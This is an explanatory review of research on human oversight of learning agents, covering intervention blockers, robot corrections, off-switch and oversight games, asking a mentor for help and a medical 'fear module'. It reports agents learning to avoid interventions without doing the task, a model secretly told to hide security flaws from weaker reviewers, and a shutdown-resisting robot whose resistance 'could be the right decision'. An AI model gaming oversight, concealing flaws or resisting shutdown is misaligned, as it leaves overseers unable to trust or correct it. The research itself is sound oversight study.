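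The formula also means that a better agent can take more human time to oversee, because it provides fewer examples of what to block. In Space Invaders, the agent learned not to shoot the left barrier and then stayed beside it, where it met no penalties. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for it to reach the other barriers would have taken 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right. This approach works when designers know where the danger is.

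Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and ledges, is a harder case. An agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds a frame, watching them all would take about two and a half years of continuous work. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their version of the method would not scale to such games. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or letting the person take a break while the agent is far from danger. The method also cannot be used for tasks that happen too fast for a person to oversee and cannot be slowed down.

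### Corrections on real robots

Human intervention has since become common in robot training, although its main aim is usually faster learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to insert computer memory, fit a timing belt and assemble a shelf, among other tasks. A person with a 3D mouse took control when an arm got stuck or was about to enter a state it could not recover from. A correction like this marks an action as wrong, as a block does, and also demonstrates a better one.

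The HIL-SERL system starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and gives a reward when a classifier labels the camera images as showing a completed task. The person's corrections go into the same buffer as the demonstrations, and half of every training batch comes from that buffer. The agent therefore keeps training on the corrections after the person stops making them.

The robots succeeded in every trial, with 100 trials for most tasks. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for nearly all tasks and 6 hours for the timing belt. Corrections mattered most on the difficult tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48 percent for inserting memory and zero for assembling a car dashboard.

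Luo and colleagues plot the share of time under human control for some tasks, and in those tasks it fell to zero by the end of training. The robots then worked alone, which is better evidence of independence than the Pong agent gave. But a robot that succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3 percent, and Luo and colleagues measured success, not harm. A separate low-level controller also limited the arms' movements during contact to keep training safe. Luo and colleagues did not vary the conditions much or test the robots in unstructured surroundings.

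Rescuing an agent from a mistake can make it less likely to avoid that mistake. Suppose a robot arm jams a memory card, and the person frees the card and finishes the insertion. The reward for success then raises the value of the jammed state, so the agent has less reason to avoid jams. Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long interventions that end in success, because they make the agent overestimate its prospects. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly criticizes existing methods for training on every step in the same way, even when a success included human help, and so crediting the wrong steps.

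Newer systems are designed to use less human time. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026) reports 28 percent less human effort across six robot tasks, and a 48 percent smaller loss of performance when conditions changed after training. AutoSERL, the system in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replaces the person with automatic interventions based on a single demonstration. If the starting position is fixed, AutoSERL switches off the interventions once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten of them. Researchers also use corrections to fine-tune large models that turn images and instructions into movements, as *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes.

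### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

A robot can also learn to avoid its overseer's interventions without learning what the overseer wants. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated lander whose overseer presses an emergency stop when the lander descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid the stop learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

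They measure how informative an overseer's interventions are by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies that minimize interventions. Suppose an agent can take Route A for a reward of 10, take Route B, or stay parked for a reward of 0, and the overseer blocks only Route B. The agent can avoid being blocked by taking Route A or staying parked, so the difference is 10. If the overseer also objected to staying parked, only Route A would be left and the difference would be zero.

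The remedy is to start from a policy that has some useful knowledge of the task, such as one that imitates demonstrations, and then penalise both interventions and departures from that policy during training. The lander still tends to land, and it mainly changes the behaviour that led to interventions. This method improved performance across strong and weak forms of intervention, whereas training the agent only to avoid interventions worked well only when they were highly informative.

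The agents trained by Saunders and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they also earned points from the game. Without such a reward, a low intervention rate is poor evidence of success, and someone has to check that the agent is doing its task.

### Judging clips from a learned simulator

A person can also judge danger in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called DROPJ on a car-racing game. A neural network first learns to simulate the game from recorded drives. The person then drives in this simulator for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, and spends about 66 minutes comparing 500 pairs of short clips from those drives.

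For each pair, the person reports whether each clip is safe, meaning that the car stays off the grass. If only one is safe, it wins automatically with a label of 1. If both are safe, the person picks the better one, which gets a label of 0.75. If both are unsafe, they tie at 0.5. A reward model then learns to predict the labels:

predicted label = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Here Δ is the difference in total predicted reward between the winning clip and the other. Training moves Δ toward about 1.1 when the label is 0.75, but keeps increasing it when the label is 1, because the prediction gets closer to 1 without reaching it. Without the safety question, every preference has a label of 1, so training pushes Δ up as strongly for a slightly faster clip as for one that avoids an accident.

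Kazantzidis and colleagues prove that safety labels have a stronger effect on uncertain predictions during training. They present this as proof that the procedure puts safety first, but it doesn't guarantee how the car will drive. The experiments are more persuasive. Cars trained with safety reasons slowed down on bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone, although they scored lower than cars whose trainer could also declare a tie. A car trained on a second person's answers never touched the grass in its ten test drives. An ordinary reinforcement learner, trained in the game itself with the true reward, spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best score.

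The method tolerated many more errors in answers about style than in answers about danger. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60 percent of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still kept off the grass. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips, the method worked with error rates of up to 10 percent but failed above 15 percent. Two people who labelled the same clips disagreed on about 2 percent of the unsafe pairs that both had answered, and on 23 percent of the safe ones.

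In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the person also named the most serious hazard in each pair. Giving grass a slightly lower weight than potholes made the car avoid nearly all potholes but drive on the grass more often. Lowering the weight for collisions had the side effect of letting other cars push the agent's car into potholes.

The 71 minutes of human work do not include the time spent recording drives. Kazantzidis and colleagues assume that such recordings already exist, but for the experiment they made 600 by hand, which adds about five hours at half a minute each. The recordings also have to contain failures, or the simulator cannot show what an accident looks like. Where real failures would be too damaging, the researchers suggest staging mild ones, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain.

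### Inferring danger from careful behaviour

People slow down and take more care near serious danger, and an agent could learn from this without seeing an accident. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) tested this idea in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, using a small grid with a cliff. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an expert's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Ordinary demonstrations show that the expert avoids the cliff, but little about how bad a fall would be.

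In their game, a player can give up points for more control. At care level c, a move goes in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and each additional level takes the same number of points. Suppose each level takes 1 point and every slip ends in a fall. Moving from level 9 to level 10 lowers the chance of a slip by 1/1,024, so it is worthwhile only if a fall loses the player more than 1,024 points. Moving to level 11 lowers the chance by another 1/2,048. An expert who stops at level 10 therefore reveals that a fall loses the player between 1,024 and 2,048 points.

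Ten games played by one of the researchers were enough to show that the cliff was catastrophic, although the estimates varied considerably. A standard method without care levels greatly underestimated the penalty after 10,000 simulated runs. The experiment was small, and the player indicated the level of care by holding down a key. A real system would have to infer care from something like speed, but people also move slowly when they are tired or unfamiliar with a tool. The method can't reveal dangers the expert doesn't know about.

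### After the person leaves

Whether an agent learns the danger or comes to rely on the blocker depends partly on how the system records a blocked action. Suppose the agent proposes Route B and the blocker sends it down Route A, which pays 10. There are three ways to record this:

- If the system records the 10 under Route B, the agent learns that B is as good as A.
- If it records the 10 under Route A, the agent learns nothing about B.
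- If it also records a penalty under Route B, the agent learns to avoid B.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls a blocker a "shield", advises updating value estimates using the action that was carried out, not only the unsafe action the agent proposed. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some algorithms learn as if nobody had overridden them, while others learn to avoid overrides that reduce their reward.

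Even a penalty can wear off once designers switch off the blocker, because a run of good trips can restore Route B's high estimate, just as it can after a crash. The agent must first try Route B again, but random exploration or forgetting can cause it to do so.

The Pong results suggest that forgetting alone is enough to make removing the blocker unsafe. An agent that attempts a catastrophe in 1.2% of its episodes would cause about 120 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes without a blocker. Saunders and colleagues therefore never remove the blocker. A possible alternative, based on the same results, is to stop the agent's learning when the blocker leaves and have it always take its most probable action. An agent run this way attempted no catastrophes, but it could not adapt to anything new.

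A robot trained with corrections usually works without anyone blocking its actions, so its own policy has to be safe. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a newer system in the same line of research as HIL-SERL, tests its final policies on five real tasks with no human intervening. Such tests are necessary, but they cover only the situations the testers set up. DROPJ's car drove well when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both, probably because it had learned to recognise safety by colour.

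A blocker that stays in place needs new labels as the agent reaches new situations, so Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds. A designer could also add every catastrophe that the blocker missed to its training data, as intrinsic fear does with its danger buffer. In Road Runner, where the game reports each death, this might have corrected the blocker's errors at the top of the screen after a few deaths, so that the agent couldn't keep exploiting them. Neither the blocker nor the agent would be corrected for harm that nobody detects.

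## Agents that decide when to ask for help

A person who blocks an agent's dangerous actions has to watch every step, and more of that time is wasted as danger becomes rarer. An agent that asks for help only when it needs it would save most of this time. This works only if the agent benefits from asking and can tell when it should.

### Why an uncertain agent gains by deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest model of why an agent would ask for help. A robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows how good the plan is, either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

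Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who is always right | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a person who is wrong 30% of the time | 7 | −3 | 3 |
| Wait for a person who tosses a coin | 5 | −5 | 1 |

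Waiting for a reliable person raises the average by 4, because the person prevents the bad outcome and allows the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. A robot that reasons like this has no incentive to disable its off switch, since it expects the person to press it only when the plan is a mistake.

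The advantage of waiting shrinks as the person becomes less reliable. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as in the table, waiting beats acting only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be (here, less than 40 percent of the time). A robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan would wait only for a person who is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting for a perfect person and loses by waiting for anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not.

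They also model a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The person allows a plan worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β at 5, the person misjudges a plan worth 10 about 12 percent of the time and a plan worth 1 about 45 percent of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

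gain = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of being overruled

Responsiveness measures how much more likely the person is to allow the plan as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

A robot with no idea what people want can't choose a useful plan to propose, so designers shouldn't make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty did more harm when it had more actions to choose from. In the model, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

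### What asking is worth on the two routes

The same calculation works for the two routes from earlier, where Route A always pays 10 and Route B averages 14.8, with a loss of 500 on one trip in a hundred. Suppose the agent can ask a person before each trip on Route B, and each question costs 2 in time and delay. The person spots a share p of the dangerous trips and sends the agent down Route A instead. The average is then

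0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × [10p − 500(1 − p)] − 2 = 12.8 + 5.1p

This is higher than 14.8, so asking helps, only if the person catches more than about 39 percent of dangers. If the person catches them all, the average rises to 17.9.

Each false alarm replaces a reward of 20 with a reward of 10, so a person who raises more false alarms must catch a larger share of dangers for asking to be worthwhile. If they catch 80 percent of dangers, asking stops being worthwhile once they also divert more than about 21 percent of safe trips.

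Breaking even on average is a low standard of safety, because a person who catches 39 percent of dangers still lets about 6 of the original 10 disasters per thousand trips happen. An agent that ranks its options by the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes would choose asking over Route A only if the person caught more than about 94 percent of dangers.

The agent also needs a reasonable estimate of the risk. If it puts the chance of disaster below about 0.39 percent, it won't pay a fee of 2 even for a perfect adviser. An agent that estimates the risk only by counting past disasters would put it at zero after a lucky run without one, and stop asking. A rule based on estimated value can therefore fail when the agent is most mistaken, so some designs make the agent ask whenever it has too little experience to support an estimate.

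### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can correct a poor estimate by experimenting, but only if it survives the experiment. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent has no information about which is which.

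No learning method can solve this problem without help. Suppose there is a second world in which the two actions have swapped effects. An agent that chooses the first action with probability p ends up in Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one of them its probability of failure is at least 1/2. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence until it acts, and then it is too late. The agent can solve the problem by asking one question of someone who knows the answer.

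Most of learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can recover from anything it does, for example because it restarts after each episode. Some work compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that measure, an agent trapped where all its remaining actions are equally bad is performing perfectly. Other methods give the agent a safe policy or a list of forbidden actions in advance, which requires designers to know the dangers.

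### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to avoid catastrophes that nobody can describe beforehand. It can hand any decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates its belief in each one as it gains experience. At every step it does the following:

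1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of its belief.
2. It values each plan by the worst average return that any of these models predicts, and finds the plan with the best such value.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs. If the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst-case value, by more than a random margin, the mentor makes the decision. The mentor also decides if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

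Suppose an agent has three models of Route B. It gives 90 percent of its belief to a model with no disasters, 8 percent to one with a disaster on 1 trip in 100, and 2 percent to one with a disaster on 1 trip in 10. The route's value is 20 under the first model, 14.8 under the second and −32 under the third. If β is 95 percent, the agent needs only the first two models, which together hold 98 percent of its belief. The worst value is then 14.8, so the agent prefers Route B. If β is 99 percent, it has to include the third model, the worst value falls to −32, and it prefers Route A.

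Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's lists include the true model of the world and the mentor's true policy, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall to zero. They then prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event in a very broad class, the chance that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

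(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true model. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent's initial belief in this trap model is c × w. Until the event happens, both models predict equally well, so experience never makes the trap model less plausible relative to the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always takes the trap model into account. Any plan that triggers the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

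If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a β of 99.99 percent limits the risk to 10 percent, and a β of 99.999 percent limits it to 1 percent. Nobody would know w or c in practice, but letting the mentor make the decisions for a long initial period would raise the agent's belief in the true model.

This design requires less of the person than blocking does. A blocker has to recognise danger in an agent's unfamiliar plans, whereas Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to act safely. Cohen and Hutter point out that someone may never cause a complicated catastrophe by accident and yet fail to recognise the steps that lead to one.

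The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is. But its caution applies to all unprecedented events, including welcome ones, so a very pessimistic agent might never make a discovery unless the mentor made it first. The design is also a mathematical ideal, because keeping track of every possible model would take an impossible amount of computing. The theorems about performance and deferring to the mentor describe the agent's behavior in the long run but don't include a bound on how long that takes.

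### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace beliefs about whole worlds with a simpler measure, the distance between the current situation and earlier ones. In each round, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of the probabilities for the actions it takes over all rounds. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor, who shows it what to do.

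Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. If a wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one for all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

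The agent can be safe under two further assumptions. The first is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's answer from another situation, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The second is that the mentor follows a rule from a known family that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

The agent then runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which gives each candidate rule a weight and lowers it when the rule disagrees with the mentor. To keep learning, the agent occasionally asks the mentor for help at random. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never recommended in a similar enough situation. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the period gets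 longer, with the settings adjusted to its length, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approach zero.

In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. Over T steps, the agent falls short of the mentor's reward by at most about T times its total extra risk in the earlier problem. Since that risk shrinks as T grows, the average shortfall per step approaches zero.

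The rate of asking falls very slowly in complicated environments. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the paper's limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out the constants, this gives:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Over a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
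| 100 | 93% | 87% |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this barely improves on asking all the time. The agent begins with no data, so its questions have to cover the whole range of situations. They suggest that starting from recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. Their algorithm is also too slow for practical use, so the result shows only that safe learning with fewer and fewer questions is possible in principle.

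### When both sides choose

In these theories a mentor answers every question, but real people decide how closely to pay attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025; revised 2026) models both the agent's decision about whether to ask and the person's decision about whether to oversee. A trained agent proposes an action. A control layer then chooses to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask", while the person simultaneously chooses to "trust" or to "oversee".

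| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Proposed action goes ahead | Person can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The person can't stop an agent that plays, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask. The main theorem gives a condition under which this dependence is acceptable. If the agent benefits from switching from "ask" to "play" in some state, the switch cannot make the person worse off.

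The theorem requires the game to be a Markov potential game, in which each player's value is the sum of a shared part and a private part that the player's own choices do not affect. If the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the shared part must have risen, so the person's value rises too unless their private part falls. A second condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, rules this out by requiring that the person's private part never falls when the agent asks less, as it would if the person were paid for each question.

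Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The theorem then adds little, because anything that benefits one player must benefit the other. The hard part becomes designing a reward that identifies unsafe actions correctly. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the players' rewards diverge. If each player's reward differs from a common one by up to κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can lower the person's value by as much as 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, the loss can reach 4.

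Overman and Bayati first tried the game on a grid to which they had added lava after training the agent. The simulated person could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so each correction was a random safe move. With a penalty of 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, the players learned to avoid lava completely and used oversight in about 28 percent of steps.

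The larger experiment used 144 office and household tasks in which the user's instructions leave out something important, such as which guests should receive access to a smart lock. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned separately, one as the agent and one as the person. Overman and Bayati trained them on 114 tasks and tested them on the other 30, in ten runs:

| Average rate | Risky decisions | Safe steps |
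|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Person" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

If the lapses were independent, about 8 risky decisions in 1,000 would go ahead without a check. The results show that two models can learn to coordinate without communicating, but we can learn little from them about human oversight. A model played the person, and the simulation guaranteed a safe next step whenever the agent asked and the model playing the person oversaw. Training also penalised harm in simulated tasks where the researchers had already labelled the risky steps.

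### Adjusting caution to a target

A designer may not have a reward that identifies unsafe actions but may be able to tell afterwards that something went wrong. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use such feedback to adjust an agent's caution while it works. The agent always has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several reviewers, which may be weaker models, score each possible action, and the system chooses the action with the highest value of

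usefulness − λ × (sum of the differences between the action's scores and the fallback's scores)

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates its level of caution:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the failure rate the designer will accept and η is the step size. With α at 5 percent and η at 0.3, a failure raises λ by 0.285 and a success lowers it by 0.015, so 19 successes cancel one failure.

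The guarantee follows from this bookkeeping. Above some level λ_safe, the agent always chooses the fallback, which never causes a loss, so λ can rise no further. Because every failure pushes λ up, there is a limit to how many can occur. After t actions,

average loss ≤ α + [(λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1] / t

If λ starts at 0 and λ_safe is 3, a 5 percent target guarantees an average loss of at most 8.7 percent after 300 actions and 5.4 percent after 3,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

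Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch for each task. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. The scores came from ten reviews by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and the minimal patch was the fallback. The last column of the table is calculated for comparison. It shows how many tasks a system would solve if it ignored the reviews and chose at random between the thorough and minimal patches, picking the thorough one just often enough to reach the same rate of flaws.

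| Setting | Flawed patches | Tasks solved | Tasks solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rate stayed close to the target, as the theorem predicts, but the update rule can reach its target even with poor reviewers by using the fallback more often. The method beat random choice by only one to four tasks out of 300, which is little evidence that the reviewers could tell flawed patches from sound ones. At the 5 percent target, the system solved about 7 more tasks than the fallback alone and accepted 15 patches with security flaws.

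The results were better in a text-based adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tracks unethical acts such as stealing and betrayal. With a 15 percent target, the agent's rate of avoidable violations was 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent without oversight, and it earned about the same reward (55.5 versus 54.0). Mixing the unrestricted agent with the fallback at random would have earned roughly 46 at that violation rate.

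Overman and Bayati note that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run average and becomes more cautious only after a failure. With a target of one disaster in 200 trips, the agent would still take Route B about half the time, as it did under a limit on average cost.

### Competent helpers and recognisable danger

All these designs rely on sound judgement from outside the agent. Cohen and Hutter, like Plaut and colleagues, take safety to mean being nearly as safe as the mentor, so their guarantees are worthless if the mentor is careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) disputes that ordinary users can fill this role for AI agents just because the software asks their permission.

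The helper also has to be available. A surgeon supervising a robot can take over within seconds, but a driver who has stopped watching the road may not be able to. If the adviser on Route B catches 80 percent of dangers when paying attention but attends to only half of the questions, the overall catch rate is 40 percent, barely enough to make asking worthwhile. The agent's default when it gets no answer also matters. The robot in the off-switch game waits, but in the Oversight Game the action goes ahead if the person isn't overseeing.

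An agent can have less reason to defer when it knows more. Overman and Bayati (2025) cite an extension of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues, in which a robot that shares the person's goals may still resist shutdown because it has seen something the person has not. Resisting could be the right decision, but the person could not easily tell it from a malfunction.

The agent's ability to recognise when it should ask is at least as important as the quality of the help. Suppose the adviser catches 80 percent of the dangers they hear about, and the agent asks about only some of its trips on Route B, including 5 percent of the safe ones:

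| Dangerous trips the agent asks about | Average return | Disasters per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| All trips, safe or dangerous | 16.9 | 2.0 |

An agent that asks selectively earns more than one that asks every time only if it picks out more than about 54 percent of the dangerous trips. Even then it has more disasters, because it never asks the adviser about the dangerous trips it misses.

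Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and they describe detecting unfamiliar situations as a major open problem. They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a system that compares only sizes would treat the spots as nearly identical and wouldn't ask for help. Disagreement between several networks is a common substitute for a perfect measure, but Young showed that it is unreliable. An agent with a faulty measure would keep asking for help in unfamiliar situations that are harmless and fail to ask in some that are dangerous.

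## Passing risky decisions to a person in medicine and software

Even when an agent asks for help at the right moment, it still needs a person who reads the question carefully and judges it well. One proposal for medical AI relies on clinicians to do this, and coding agents already ask programmers for permission many times a day. Nobody has tested the medical proposal, but developers of coding agents have measured how well people answer these requests.

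### A fear module for medical AI

Thurzo and Thurzo (2025), in *Embedding Fear in Medical AI*, propose a "fear module" for AI systems that diagnose patients or recommend treatments. The module has five parts:

- A risk model estimates the probability of serious harm and updates it as new test results arrive.
- Training penalises actions that led to complications or near-misses.
- An uncertainty measure estimates how far the system can trust its own prediction.
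- A memory of past errors makes the system more careful with similar cases.
- If risk or uncertainty rises above a set limit, the system passes the decision to a clinician.

The penalties serve the same purpose as the fear penalties for danger states. The last step differs because it brings in a person who may have information the system lacks.

The main example is a decision about whether to operate on a brain aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery that a surgeon can close off with a clip. The system estimates a 7 percent risk of catastrophic bleeding during the operation, which is above its limit. The estimate is also uncertain because the patient's anatomy is unusual. The system flags the case instead of recommending surgery, and the neurosurgeon decides.

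A limit on surgical risk alone could flag the safer option. If the same aneurysm had a 15 percent chance of catastrophic bleeding without surgery, operating would be less dangerous than waiting. The system therefore has to weigh the risk of the operation against its benefit.

### An error in the formula

Thurzo and Thurzo combine the three quantities in a single score:

U = w₁R − w₂B − w₃Q

Here R is the risk, B the expected benefit and Q the uncertainty. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect clinical priorities. When U falls below a threshold, the system escalates the decision to a clinician.

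As printed, the formula has nearly the opposite of its intended effect. Higher risk raises U, which makes escalation less likely, and higher benefit lowers U, which makes escalation more likely. Only the uncertainty term works as intended. Escalating when U is high would correct the risk and benefit terms, but more uncertainty would then make escalation less likely.

In their published reply to a reviewer, Thurzo and Thurzo describe the rule they had in mind. The module should trigger when the risk is high, the uncertainty is high and the benefit is not overwhelming. A score that fits this description is

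C = w₁R − w₂B + w₃Q

with escalation when C is above a threshold. The table compares the two versions for invented cases, with benefit and uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, w₁ at 10 and the other weights at 1. The printed version escalates below −0.5 and the corrected one above 0.4.

| Case | Printed score U | Corrected score C |
|---|---|---|
| Risk 7%, benefit 0.5, uncertainty 0.4 | −0.2, no escalation | 0.6, escalates |
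| Risk 1%, benefit 0.5, uncertainty 0.4 | −0.8, escalates | 0.0, no escalation |
| Risk 7%, benefit 0.9, uncertainty 0.4 | −0.6, escalates | 0.2, no escalation |

With the printed formula, the system would send the 1 percent case to the surgeon and recommend the 7 percent operation by itself.

The corrected score still lets a large enough benefit cancel any risk, as in the third case, and the estimate of the benefit comes from the same system whose reliability is in doubt. A separate limit on risk, applied regardless of the benefit, would prevent this but produce more alerts.

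The paper also describes other triggers that would give different results. In one passage, the system escalates if either risk or uncertainty is too high. In another, it steps in only if the risk is above X percent and its confidence is below Y percent. A confident forecast of a 7 percent risk could trigger the first rule but not the second. Developers would have to choose one rule before anyone could test the module.

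### Over-caution, manipulation and responsibility

Thurzo and Thurzo accept there is no direct evidence that an AI with a fear module does better than one without. One reviewer called the concept entirely theoretical and asked for a simulation. Thurzo and Thurzo responded with a hypothetical walk-through of the aneurysm case and said that tests on past medical data or in a simple simulation should follow.

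They acknowledge that an emergency system might wait for a doctor's confirmation before starting a life-saving treatment, and that the delay could harm the patient. They would therefore let the module warn but not veto, and have the system continue low-risk care, such as the current treatment, until someone responds. Developers would set the limits by running the system on past cases, much as they would choose the cut-off for a diagnostic test. The limits would be higher in emergencies, where delay is dangerous, and lower for rare diseases or vulnerable patients.

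A higher limit in emergencies reduces delays but also reduces human review in some of the highest-stakes cases. Whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly a doctor can respond and how often the doctor improves on the system's choice, neither of which can be determined from the design alone.

An attacker could also target the module by tampering with a patient's readings. False readings could keep the system in a state of alarm and delay treatment, or hide a real danger so that no alarm sounds. Thurzo and Thurzo suggest checking critical readings against independent sources and watching for unusual patterns in the data.

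Their example of the responsibility problem is a surgical robot whose fear module prevents an incision, after which the patient gets worse. They want final authority and liability to stay with clinicians or their institutions. The system would log its recommendations for later review, and clinical governance bodies would set rules for when staff should follow a warning. This settles who makes the decision, but it is less clear that a doctor should take the blame for dismissing a correct warning that came after fifty false ones.

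### How clinicians respond to alerts

False warnings are hard to avoid when real danger is rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients are in serious danger, and the module flags 9 of them along with 5 percent of the others. Clinicians then receive about 59 alerts, and only 9, or 15 percent, concern a patient in danger. People who receive many false alerts tend to stop reading alerts closely, a problem known as alert fatigue.

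Hospitals had this problem long before current AI, with software that warns about drug interactions and allergies. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. In a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

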